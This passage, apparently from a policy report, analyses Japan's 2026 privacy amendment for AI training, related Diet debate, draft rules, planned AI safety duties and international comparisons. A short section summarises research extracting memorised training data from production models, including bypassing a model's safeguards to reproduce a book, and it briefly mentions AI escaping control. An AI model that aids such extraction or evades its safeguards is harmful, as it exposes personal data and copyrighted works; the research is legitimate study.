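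The government replied that the exception's ban on results about individuals goes further than the APPI's existing rules for anonymised and pseudonymised information. It considered the risk of identification or leaks extremely low.

But the government responded to the witnesses' account of what training does mainly by citing legal requirements. Training could still leave information about individuals in a model even if the law prohibits it.

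*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues, 2023) showed that training data can be recovered from ChatGPT. When the researchers asked the model to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text. From this text they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200. In a sample of the outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

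Newer models still have the problem. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues gave four commercial models the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%, though the researchers had not tried to bypass either model's safeguards. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it reproduced 96% of a book in one case. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

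Models memorise repeated text, such as a famous novel with many copies online, far more readily than text they have seen once. A patient's record in a large training set is closer to text seen once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested how well an outsider's attack can detect whether an individual document was in a model's training set. They trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, along with many comparison models trained on different selections of it. Given one document from the training set and one from outside, the attack would pick the right one less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing.

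The government's description of the risk as "extremely low" is therefore plausible for one record among billions of documents, but too confident as a general statement. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a few thousand case histories, especially if some patients appear many times. None of these studies measured leakage of Japanese medical records, so the PPC would do better to require tests of each model than to rely on a general estimate.

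### Profiling and children

The bill had no specific rule on profiling. Members in both houses gave the example of combining parents' income with children's school results and then treating the children differently. The government again relied on the APPI's ban on improper use, which it said could cover AI that encourages illegal discrimination.

This deals with only part of the problem, because unfair treatment is not always illegal. A tutoring company that uses such predictions to offer its best teachers only to children from rich families might not be breaking any discrimination law.

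Members also raised the case of an abusive parent who gives consent on a child's behalf under the new rule for under-16s. Uga wants the PPC to address conflicts of interest between parent and child in its rules. He notes that some local governments used to require the child's consent as well when the two had conflicting interests.

### Surcharges, orders and group lawsuits

Opposition members in both houses called the surcharges too low and their scope too narrow. The government answered that Japan had never had surcharges for privacy violations and so had to make a "small start". It said it would reconsider the amounts and conditions when it reviews the law after three years. Tuoi Tre News reported that the limit to cases affecting more than 1,000 people reflected business concerns that broader penalties would discourage legitimate uses of data.

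In the upper house, the Communists objected most strongly to the surcharge's omission of poor security, which causes many serious leaks. The government said that a surcharge for all security failures would be disproportionate, because they range from deliberate neglect to honest mistakes. It also said that it would be difficult to calculate how much money a business had saved by neglecting security.

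Neither reason requires leaving out security failures altogether. The Act already limits surcharges to businesses that failed to take due care, and the Diet could have set a similar test for gross neglect of security. Surcharges for these failures are hard to calculate because the government chose to base surcharges on gains. As Uga points out, the European Union and China set the maximum penalty at a fixed sum or a percentage of the previous year's turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators there often impose much less, but companies have to plan for the worst case.

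Uga adds that the omission is unfair to competitors. A company can spend very little on security, undercut its rivals' prices, lose its customers' data and still keep the money it saved. The harm may also grow as more organisations hold copies of the same records. After the law passed, Harumichi Yuasa warned in *｢個人情報保護法改正｣でAI開発は進むが･･･* (2026) that using data without consent would increase the risk of both crime and privacy violations.

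Uga nevertheless values the bill most for its enforcement measures. Under the old law, the PPC could normally order a business to stop only after the business had ignored a recommendation without good reason and serious harm was imminent. Orders were rare, and there was only one emergency order, which needs no prior recommendation, in some 20 years. The amendment lowers both thresholds. Uga would have gone further and removed the need for a recommendation, because information is almost impossible to erase once it has spread online.

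He also regrets that the government dropped lawsuits by consumer groups, which business had opposed for fear of a flood of claims. The record of similar laws suggests that the fear was exaggerated:

- Lawsuits under the freedom of information law have averaged fewer than 20 a year.
- Approved consumer groups bring about five suits a year to stop unlawful business practices.
- Consumer groups bring about one suit a year to establish that a business owes money to many customers.
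- In 2015 the Diet gave people an enforceable right to have businesses disclose or correct their data, and no wave of lawsuits followed.

These figures weaken businesses' objection, though they also suggest that group lawsuits might have been too rare to deter many companies. Uga's stronger argument is that the PPC, with about 240 staff, cannot detect every violation and so needs private organisations to help enforce the law. The government told the Diet it was still working out how group lawsuits would fit with existing consumer law.

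### Foreign companies and the other "colony"

Foreign companies can also use the statistics exception. Members of the Democratic Party for the People and Sanseito asked what would stop businesses with links to foreign intelligence services from obtaining Japanese data. They raised fears of a "digital colony" and asked whether Japan needed a register of foreign agents.

Sanseito used almost the same image as Matsumoto to reach the opposite conclusion. Matsumoto feared that Japan would depend on foreign AI if its developers lacked data, while Sanseito feared that the bill would put the data itself in foreign hands. Both outcomes are possible, and the exception favours neither, because it doesn't reserve the data for Japanese developers. A large American company may be better able than a start-up in Osaka to use a million Japanese medical records.

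The government replied that the bill left the rules on transfers abroad unchanged. It said it would work with other ministries and foreign regulators to prevent an uncontrolled outflow of data, and would withhold state-held data if supplying it would harm the public interest. It did not plan to restrict companies from countries that deny Japan similar access.

It acknowledged that enforcement had limits. The PPC could have a surcharge order delivered abroad through a consulate and seize the company's assets in Japan if it did not pay, but collecting the money would be difficult if the company had no assets there. The threat of a surcharge is therefore weakest against a small foreign company with no office or property in Japan, the kind of recipient that worried these members most.

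### What the supplementary resolutions asked for

The two committees' resolutions cover the same subjects in the same order, but the upper house committee, which voted seven weeks later, changed several items in response to the debate. Watanabe reprints both texts, and these are the most important differences:

| Subject | Lower house committee, 21 May | Upper house committee, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
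| Meaning of producing statistics | Avoid a narrow reading that would shrink the exception | Interpret it properly, so as to protect people and not discourage AI development |
| Identifying people | Make sure nobody can identify a person by matching the data with other information | The same, taking full account of the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive facts |
| Sensitive information | Good security and supervision of contractors | Priority supervision by the PPC, revised medical guidelines, and a clear position on doctors' confidentiality and research ethics |
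| Public notices | PPC should keep track of them and publish information | PPC should monitor them, including those of foreign companies, and demand reports where appropriate |
| Surcharges | Clear guidelines that do not make businesses too cautious, and effective deterrence of repeat offenders | Clear guidelines and deterrence, and continued review of the amounts and conditions |

The first row matters most for AI developers. The lower house committee asked the PPC to keep the exception broad, but the upper house committee replaced that request with a more balanced one. Developers can cite the lower house text to argue for a broad definition, while patients' groups who oppose one can cite the upper house text.

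Both committees asked the government to keep studying rules on profiling, including profiling that infers people's beliefs from the advertisements they have viewed or the things they have bought. They also asked it to keep working on group lawsuits and to consider incentives for privacy-enhancing technologies. If contact lists reach criminals, the committees want the PPC to issue emergency orders without hesitation and impose surcharges quickly.

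Watanabe sees the upper house's fourth item, on sensitive information, as a substitute for the amendment that its committee had just rejected. The members who wanted patients' records out of the exception obtained a request for closer supervision and better guidelines. The PPC can do a good deal in response, such as telling hospitals exactly which fields to delete before they share a record. But it cannot restore the consent requirement that the amendment would have kept. It will also need people to carry out the supervision, and both committees asked the government in their final item to give it more staff and a larger budget.

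## Since July 2026: detailed rules and new controls

Resolutions are only requests, and the PPC has to address most of the points in these two through rules it is still writing. The e-Gov Data Portal lists a PPC paper of 31 July 2026, two weeks after promulgation, on its plans for carrying out the new law, and an overview from 26 August of the matters left to orders and rules. On 1 October the PPC's secretariat presented a 53-page draft on the statistics exception, contractors and data leaks.

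That autumn the government was also planning to make holders of large data sets notify it before they share sensitive personal data. It planned to add duties and penalties to the AI Promotion Act as well.

### The PPC's draft rules

Nothing in the October draft is final. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the secretariat put each proposal to the commission as a question, invited additions to several lists, and gave no date for the rules to take effect. The only deadline is in the Act, which requires the main provisions to take effect by 16 July 2028.

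| Subject | Settled by the Act or by government answers in the Diet | Proposed or still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI development that qualifies | The result must describe the data as a whole and no individual | Which activities pose little enough risk |
| Public notice | Both parties must publish their names and what the recipient will produce | Proposed: one web page per arrangement, naming both parties and readable by search engines |
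| Agreement | It must be written or electronic and state that the parties are using the exception | What else it must contain |
| Unneeded information | Suppliers may share only what the recipient needs | How suppliers and recipients should remove the rest |
| Contractors | They may not use a client's data beyond the job | The terms on which contractors that only follow instructions get lighter duties |
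| Data leaks | Businesses need not tell the people affected in some low-risk cases | Proposed: reporting many small leaks to the PPC in batches |

AI developers most need to know which projects qualify for the exception. The main open question is whether the PPC will let it cover training a model that will later be used to assess individuals, such as one that reads chest scans or evaluates borrowers. The two committees' resolutions differ on how broadly to read the exception.

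According to Rijo, the secretariat reasons that businesses increasingly want to pool data held by several companies, and that statistics with no link to particular people pose little risk to anyone's rights. This is convincing for a table of spending by age group, but less so for a language model that may repeat its training data. The upper house committee had asked the PPC to take that risk into account.

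A diagram in the draft also lists web scraping as a way to acquire public sensitive information, so the secretariat clearly means the exception to cover crawlers. A footnote extends the sharing route to personal information that nobody has compiled in a database, such as the contents of a box of unsorted letters. The route also overrides the APPI's limits on changing the purpose for which a business uses information. A pharmacy chain that collected addresses only to deliver parcels could therefore supply them to an AI developer that needed them to produce statistics.

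The most concrete proposal is to put the notices on a single searchable page. Without it, a hospital might publish its notice as a scanned document deep in its website, and the developer might publish another somewhere else. With it, a patient could type in the hospital's name and find out which company had received its records, though she still could not make the hospital leave hers out.

The page would be less useful to people whose information came from the web. If a firm in Fukuoka collects someone's post about a neighbour's stroke, the neighbour has no reason to search for that firm, and the notice would not name him.

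Searchable pages would help the PPC monitor notices, including those of foreign companies, as the upper house committee had asked. Journalists and patients' groups could check them too. But the pages would also help competitors learn about a project, which companies had feared when the PPC consulted them in 2025. A company that intends to misuse data may not publish a notice, so the PPC will need other ways to find violations.

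The draft's proposals on leaks could free some staff for that work. Leaks that affect one person make up 84% of the reports the PPC receives. A clinic that mails a test result to the wrong address, for example, could report the error later, together with other small mistakes. The PPC had postponed this idea in January.

The secretariat left the rules on improper use, the enforcement provisions and the guidelines to later meetings. The October draft does not discuss the rules on children and face data either. Several of the Diet's requests therefore remain open, including clear guidelines on surcharges, revised medical guidelines, and a position on doctors' duty of confidentiality. A hospital cannot yet design a data-sharing project with confidence, even if it agrees with everything the secretariat has proposed.

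Watanabe sums up the amendment as making data easier to obtain and increasing the penalties for misusing it. The PPC has begun with the rules on obtaining data. This need not leave people unprotected, because the exception and the surcharge belong to the same group of provisions, but the PPC has to finish the enforcement rules in time for both.

### A plan to make data holders notify the government

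During the Diet debate, the government answered fears about foreign access to Japanese data mainly by citing the existing rules on transfers abroad. Less than three months after the law passed, it was planning a further control, this time under economic security law.

The Economic Security Promotion Act, in force since 2022, supports important technologies and supply chains and provides for advance checks on equipment used by operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 October 2026 InfoQuest, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported a plan to amend the act so that organisations with large data sets would have to notify the government before passing sensitive personal data to a third party.

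The reported reason is that hostile foreign actors could make more use of such data as AI improves. They might search it for people to watch or blackmail, including people involved in important decisions. Bank transfers could reveal that an official has gambling debts, and location records could show whom she meets.

The plan covers medical histories, location data, fingerprints and face recognition data, genetic data, and records of financial transactions. The APPI's category of sensitive personal information does not cover a person's bank transfers or movements in themselves. That category is meant to prevent discrimination, while the planned duty is about what a foreign state could do with the data.

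The duty would depend on how much data an organisation holds. Kyodo's sources expected it to apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals. The government also planned to apply it when an organisation stores data with an outside cloud service or data centre. This could matter more than the rule on sharing to a hospital that keeps its records on another company's servers, because the hospital might have to notify the government even if it gives no one the records for their own use.

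Notification alone would delay or discourage a transfer but not forbid it. The government was also considering a much stronger control, a system for deciding, mainly on national security grounds, whether to allow a transfer.

Suppose the hospital in Kobe holds enough records to come under the duty and wants to share its chest scans with an AI developer. It would have to meet the conditions of the statistics exception and also notify the government, which might be able to stop the transfer. The report refers to third parties in general, so the duty might apply even if the developer were Japanese.

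The plan regulates transfers, so a hospital that trained a model on its own patients' records using its own computers would have no transfer to notify. But a developer that depends on other organisations for data could lose access to it if the government blocked the transfer. The plan would affect AI training indirectly, through the kind of data sharing that the privacy amendment was meant to encourage.

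The government could still reconcile the two policies by letting domestic hospitals share records for research or AI while examining transfers to companies under foreign control. But it told the Diet in the summer that it did not plan to restrict companies from countries that deny Japan similar access. Screening recipients based on who controls them would come close to such a restriction.

An expert panel was expected to start discussing the plan in late October, including penalties for organisations that avoid notifying. It was also likely to discuss rules for data centres and cloud providers, while trying not to hinder their business unnecessarily. The government aimed to submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session, so the Diet could vote on the new duty before the statistics exception takes effect.

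### Why the government is revising the AI Promotion Act

The second measure grew out of worries about what powerful AI systems can do. In June 2026 the government issued a draft revision of its Basic Plan for AI, about six months after adopting the original. The draft highlighted cyberattacks that use AI, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026).

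The Cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July. *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) points out that the government promised in the plan to review its AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act, actively and continuously. The paper adds that in substance only one of the Act's 28 articles places a duty on companies.

A working group on the legal framework first met on 28 October. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), a news site's account of the group's papers, lists seven members, with the law professor George Shishido as chair. They include Naoto Ikegai, who had called for monitoring of the 2025 guidelines, and ABEJA's Yosuke Okada, who had warned against rules that bind only Japanese companies. On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference hosted by France that Japan would review the Act and related rules.

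At the first meeting, members said the government's power to investigate under Article 16 worked in some cases but not others. One difficulty is that the article refers to cases where someone has already violated people's rights. If a model shows signs that it could help an attacker shut down a power grid, the government may want information before anyone is harmed, and members questioned whether Article 16 let it demand a report at that stage.

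The group gave firmer evidence in its outline of 18 November. According to a later article in Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the group wrote that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. It did not name the businesses or the investigations, so it is unclear whether the businesses were foreign or what they refused to disclose. Even so, the admission undermines the 2025 Act's reliance on voluntary cooperation.

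### Whom the new duties would cover

The working group proposed binding rules only for AI above a certain level of capability, and only for the risk that such AI causes serious disruption through misuse or unexpected behaviour. Its examples of misuse were cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover everything else.

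The duties would fall on companies that provide AI services, and the group thought other laws could mostly deal with users who commit crimes. It also wanted to be cautious about imposing the same duties on companies that only build another firm's AI into their products. If the Osaka company based its health chatbot on an American model, for example, the American provider would be responsible for making the underlying model safe. The group would also consider exempting specialised services that pose little risk.

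The law would cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. This addresses the upper house committee's 2025 request about uncooperative foreign companies and, at least in principle, Okada's concern. Members of the working group warned that if the government could not enforce the rules abroad, Japanese firms would still bear most of the burden.

They also raised the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If nobody knows who developed such a model, it is unclear which company the government could order to make it safer.

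The group has not set the level of capability. Its papers compare the EU's and California's thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. One member objected that future models will need less computation, so the law should also rely on tests of what they can do. Such tests would measure the risk more closely, but companies could find it harder to predict whether the law would apply to their next model.

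### Duties, orders and penalties

The 18 November outline had five parts:

- AI providers would have to take measures to keep their services safe from the specified risks.
- They would have to report serious harm, and the government could also demand reports.
- The government could recommend safety measures and then order them.
- A company could face penalties for failing to report or disobeying an order.
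- Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, would have a larger role.

The group called the penalties "indirect", because neglecting safety would not itself be an offence. Suppose criminals use a company's model to break into a hospital's network, and the government finds that the company had barely tested the model for such misuse. The company would have to report the incident, and the government could recommend or order better safeguards. If the company then complied, it would face no penalty for its earlier neglect.

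This approach suits a government that mainly wants information and cooperation, and careful companies have little to fear from an honest mistake. Its weakness is that the first failure may do the most damage. Some members raised direct penalties and emergency orders at the first meeting, but the group's outline rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI. The 2026 privacy amendment goes further because it will let the PPC take a business's gains from a violation even if the violation has stopped.

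The working group heard six companies on 11 November. Three of them argued for rather different laws:

- Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It wanted other countries to accept the same evaluations and reports.
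- Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan.
- SB Intuitions wanted the government to request only the information it needs and to protect trade secrets. It also said the law must work equally well against foreign providers, or the companies that take precautions in Japan would bear most of the cost.

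All three companies have an interest in the result. Anthropic's proposals would be easiest for a company that already produces such reports, and SB Intuitions competes with larger foreign developers. The outline reflects much of what they asked for, including consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets and coverage of foreign services. But Google's narrow approach to reporting would not fit well with the group's aim of letting the government gather information when serious harm is still only a risk.

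On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill. According to Jiji Press, it would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and let the government punish businesses that disobey its orders. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (IThome, 2026), a Chinese summary of Kyodo's report, puts more emphasis on AI that behaves unexpectedly and escapes control. The working group's outline had covered both dangers.

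The likely size of the penalties is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a small technology news site, reports fines of up to 100 million yen for companies that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. Jiji Press did not report any figures, and the 18 November outline had not set any. A fine of 100 million yen would be small for the largest AI companies, but one might still answer the government's questions to avoid a public conviction, which could damage its business in Japan.

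The government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of 2026, according to IThome's November summary of an earlier Kyodo report. It wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet. The panel's outline has no legal effect until the Diet passes a law.

The amendment would regulate how AI providers behave without limiting what data they train on. The working group said that regulating AI development or use in itself would be inappropriate, and that Japan should keep promoting both. A provider might choose to remove instructions for making weapons from its training data as a safety measure, but Article 30-4 and the privacy law's statistics exception would not change.

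The new powers may also do little for creators and patients. If a company refuses to tell the government whether it trained a model on actors' voices, the refusal would not obviously involve the kind of serious danger the working group had in mind. Article 16 would still apply, but it sets no penalty for refusing.

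## How Japan's rules compare abroad, and whether they have helped its AI industry

Article 30-4 still gives developers more freedom to copy than they have in the European Union, the United States or China, and the controls Japan was planning in late 2026 would not change the article. Japan's privacy rules on consent are looser than European law for some data and stricter than American law for other data, and the 2026 amendment will again change how they compare.

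The table shows the law as of late 2026. It draws on the EU's 2019 copyright directive and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 and Personal Data Protection Act, China's Personal Information Protection Law and 2023 rules on generative AI, and US fair use and privacy law.

| | May a developer copy protected works for training? | May it use personal data without consent? |
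|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, with no opt-out, unless a purpose is enjoyment or the use unreasonably harms the owner | Usually, for its own stated purpose; consent is normally needed for sensitive information and for sharing until the statistics exception takes effect |
| European Union | Yes, if it has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | Yes, if its legitimate interests outweigh the person's; health and other sensitive data have stricter rules |
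| United States | Only if a court would consider it fair use | Often; there is no general federal privacy law, but health and some other data have their own rules |
| China | The law has no exception for data analysis | Only on a listed ground; it may make reasonable use of public information unless the person refuses |
| Singapore | Yes, if it has lawful access; a contract cannot take this away | Yes for public data, and under conditions for improving its business or for legitimate interests |

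### Copying: Japan is more permissive than its main rivals

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, its term for automated analysis that finds patterns in large bodies of material. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) explains that one lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, while the other also lets companies copy works unless the owners opt out.

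A French newspaper can keep the legal right to refuse commercial AI training by putting a machine-readable notice on its website, but Article 30-4 gives a Japanese newspaper that posts the same notice no such right.

The European opt-out may also affect developers in Japan. According to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to follow the mining rules, wherever the training took place. A developer could train a model in Tokyo, ignore the Lyon newspaper's notice without breaking Japanese law, and then have trouble selling the model in France. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU can regulate copying done elsewhere, but a developer that wants European customers has a reason to respect the opt-out.

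American law gives developers less certainty than Japan's. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied a rival's legal summaries to train its search tool. In June 2025 a judge in California held that training Anthropic's Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Also in June, another California judge ruled for Meta but warned that training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

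That warning resembles the minority view on the Japanese subcommittee about lost demand for an illustrator's work. American developers therefore face a risk that most of its members thought Japanese law should not impose.

China's copyright law does not mention data mining, and its 2023 measures require generative AI services to respect copyright, according to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025). On paper, a Chinese developer therefore has less freedom to copy than a Japanese one. Singapore's rules are closest to Japan's, since its copyright exception covers commercial work and a website's terms cannot override it. But the exception requires lawful access and tightly limits supplying the copies to others, whereas a Japanese firm can sell a training set.

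If Japan trails the United States and China in AI, stricter copyright law cannot be the reason.

### Personal data: the answer depends on the data

Under the GDPR, an organisation generally first needs a legal ground for using personal data. The lawyer Takashi Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, contrasts this with Japan, where the rules mainly concern the stated purpose for using the data, later changes to that purpose, and sharing. Japanese law is easier to comply with for signed blog posts about jogging, because a European company has to show that it needs the posts and that its interests outweigh the writers'.

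The position reverses when one organisation shares data with another. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) notes that the APPI has no equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interests basis for sharing. A European shop may be able to justify supplying its sales records to an AI developer by weighing the interests involved. The 2026 amendment gives a Japanese shop a new exception but still does not let it weigh those interests itself.

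American developers have the most freedom with ordinary web pages, because state privacy laws such as California's largely exclude public information. But federal health privacy rules normally require a hospital to get a patient's authorisation before giving a company identifiable medical records for the company's own use, unless the hospital removes the identifiers or a review board approves the disclosure for research.

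Suppose hospitals in Kobe, Boston and Shanghai each want to give chest scans with doctors' notes to a company building a commercial AI model. The Boston hospital would normally remove the identifiers first. The Shanghai hospital would need the patients' separate consent unless it anonymised the records. Once the amendment is in force, the Kobe hospital could share the records without removing identifiers or getting consent, subject to the exception's conditions and doctors' duty of confidentiality.

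Japan's rules for this kind of data will be looser than those of both countries it is trying to catch up with. Matsumoto's argument that Japan had to hurry or become an "AI colony" may still be a reason to act, but Japan will be doing more than matching its rivals' rules.

### What the amendment may mean for data from Europe

In January 2019 the European Commission found that Japan protects personal data adequately, so European companies can send data to businesses in Japan without extra safeguards. The Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) explains that the finding covers the APPI together with Supplementary Rules, which Japan adopted to further protect Europeans' data.

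The European Commission should begin proceedings to suspend or repeal the finding if, for example, Japanese businesses do not follow the Supplementary Rules or Japan does not enforce them effectively. The GDPR requires a review at least every four years, so the next one is due by 2027, probably before the statistics exception takes effect.

The EU's GDPR also favours statistical work, treating it as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. The results should contain no personal data, and nobody should use them to make decisions about particular people. Japan's statistics exception has much the same limits.

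The safeguards differ. The GDPR requires organisations to pseudonymise data used for statistics where the work allows it, and people can object to such use unless it serves a task in the public interest. Japan's amendment has no general duty to alter the data first and no general right to object. One of the Supplementary Rules also limits Japanese recipients of Europeans' data to the purposes for which they received it, while the PPC secretariat's October draft says the sharing route overrides the APPI's limits on changing purpose.

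A German airline might send its Japanese partner the records of passengers who need wheelchairs, so that staff can help them at Narita. If the partner later wanted to share those records with an AI developer under the statistics exception, the European Commission would want to know whether the Supplementary Rule still prevents this. The PPC could avoid the problem by keeping European data out of the exception, but companies would then have to track which records came from Europe.

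South Korea's law lets organisations use pseudonymised data for statistics without consent, and in July 2026 the European Commission confirmed that the country's data protection is still adequate (*Commission finds Republic of Korea continues to provide adequate level of protection*). This is only partly reassuring for Japan, because Korean organisations have to pseudonymise the data first. Japan can also cite the amendment's surcharges, stronger powers for the PPC, and new rules on children and face data.

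Relations between Japan and the EU have been good. In September 2025 they concluded talks on extending the arrangement to universities and research, according to MLex's *Japan, EU data-protection chiefs agree to expand data-flow arrangement to academia* (2025). The PPC calls further expansion a top priority in its *Global Strategy*, so it has a strong reason to write detailed rules the Commission can accept. The Commission looks unlikely to suspend the arrangement and more likely to ask for extra protection for European data.

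### Investment and models since the 2018 reform

If permissive data law attracts AI development, there should be some sign of it in Japan, where Article 30-4 has been in force since 2019 and a narrower exception since 2010. The figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*.

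| | Japan | United States | China | United Kingdom | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | 1.1 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total, 2013–25 ($ billion) | 7.0 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 34.1 | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 56 | 1,953 | 161 | 172 | 59 | 49 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | Not charted | 50 | 30 | 1 | 5 | Not charted |
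| World rank in use of generative AI, early 2026 | 48th | 21st | Below 25th | 8th | 16th | 2nd |

Japan ranked 14th for private AI investment in 2025, down from 12th in 2023, when it received about $0.7 billion. The government used the 2023 figures to argue for the AI Promotion Act. Investment in Japan grew by more than half over those two years, about as fast as in China. But American investment more than quadrupled, from nearly 100 times Japan's to about 258 times.

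Britain and South Korea have stricter copyright laws than Japan, but their AI industries did better. Britain's exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, yet British AI companies raised more than five times as much as Japanese ones in 2025. South Korea had only proposed an exception. Its AI companies raised about 60% more than Japan's, although it has less than half the population, and it produced five notable models.

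The investment data covers only financing events such as venture capital, so it excludes what a large company like NTT spends on its own research. It also excludes Chinese state funds, which Stanford HAI says put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The research group Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand, and Stanford HAI charts only selected places, so Japan's absence from the chart does not prove that it produced no notable models.

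The comparison also cannot show whether Japan would have done worse without Article 30-4. But the figures do show that a permissive copyright law is not enough to make a country a leading developer of AI.

### More people use AI, mostly because it improved

AI use has grown much faster than investment. In the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, 58.8% of people surveyed in Japan had used generative AI, up from 26.7% a year earlier. In the other countries surveyed, the share was 75.6% in both the United States and Germany and 93.6% in China, according to *日本总务省报告*, by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). Among Japanese companies, 68.9% had a policy of using generative AI in at least some areas, compared with over 80% in the United States and Germany and 95.4% in China.

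These surveys probably overstate use. According to the white paper, the ministry questioned members of online panels, and its company survey covered only firms that had already begun to digitalise. Microsoft instead estimates the share of working-age people who used generative AI in a given period, largely from data its own products collect. Its estimate exceeded 30% in only 26 economies, and Japan was not one of them. By both measures, Japan is behind the United States but catching up.

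Microsoft attributes Japan's recent growth to better models, a wider choice of AI services and new national policies, but did not test how much each contributed. The evidence is strongest for the models. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of the Japanese questions correctly in 2023, and GPT-4o answered about 80% correctly in 2024.

American companies built both models. Article 30-4 may have made Japanese training data easier to prepare, but copying on servers in the United States falls under American law. Wider use of ChatGPT in Osaka is therefore poor evidence that Japan's data laws have helped Japanese developers.

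### Why foreign laboratories came

Two former Google researchers founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023. OpenAI opened an office there in April 2024, its first in Asia, and Anthropic opened one in October 2025. People who credit Article 30-4 with attracting AI companies can cite these arrivals, but the companies' reasons for choosing Tokyo would be better evidence than the timing.

In its announcement, OpenAI said it chose Tokyo for Japan's leadership in technology, culture of service and openness to innovation. It named customers such as Daikin and Rakuten and introduced a version of GPT-4 adapted for Japanese, but did not mention copyright. OpenAI may have had reasons it preferred not to advertise, especially when local artists were protesting against the copyright law. Still, the reasons it gave are enough to explain an office that sells and supports its products, since that work does not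 require a copyright exception for AI training.

The exception would matter more to a company deciding where to put the servers it uses to copy data and train models. Copyright law generally applies where the copying happens, so an American developer worried about fair use could rent computers in Japan without moving its researchers there. The amount of training foreign companies do in Japan would be a better test of Article 30-4, but they rarely publish it.

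Like the statistics exception, Article 30-4 also gives Japanese companies no advantage over foreign ones.

### What studies of data-mining exceptions have found

The closest statistical evidence concerns universities. *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (2021), by Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé, compared published research across countries. Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research where academics needed rights holders' express consent. Among the countries that required consent, a stronger rule of law was associated with less data mining, as would be expected if researchers were obeying copyright law.

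The result supports the general idea behind Article 30-4, that requiring consent discourages analysis. But the association the study found may have other causes, since countries with and without such a requirement also differ in other ways, such as how they fund research. The study also counted only academic articles, and an exception that helps a linguist analyse 10,000 novels may not persuade an investor to finance a language model that costs billions of yen to train.

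*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert and colleagues, examined what happens to the supply of works when they are used to train AI. In 2020 Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures, released 25,000 images for AI developers to use, including commercially. The study compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures were not. Photographers in the release left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs.

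The study examined one website's decision, so the effect of a national law may differ in size. But it supports the comment to the Japanese government that creators were deleting posts to keep them out of training data. A permissive rule can make existing works easier to use while reducing the number of new works people publish openly.

### Computing power, money, people and Japanese text

Training a large model requires data centres and skilled staff, which data law cannot supply. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. It also has the most AI specialists, though Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita. Japan's shortage of technical staff extends well beyond AI. In 2019 its economy ministry projected that the country could lack up to 790,000 IT workers by 2030.

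Funding is an even clearer constraint. The government's draft AI budget for the 2026 financial year was about $3.4 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. OpenAI raised nearly 12 times as much, $40 billion, in a single round in March 2025. Japan does have investors on that scale, but the largest, SoftBank, led that round and is also a partner in Stargate, a project to build AI data centres in the United States. Neither copyright nor privacy law was preventing SoftBank from investing that money in Japan.

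Data law can do more about the limited supply of Japanese text than about the industry's other constraints. Roughly 5% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, are in Japanese, compared with more than 40% in English. Article 30-4 lets a developer add to this supply by buying and scanning printed books without negotiating with each author, but it cannot increase the amount of good Japanese writing that exists.

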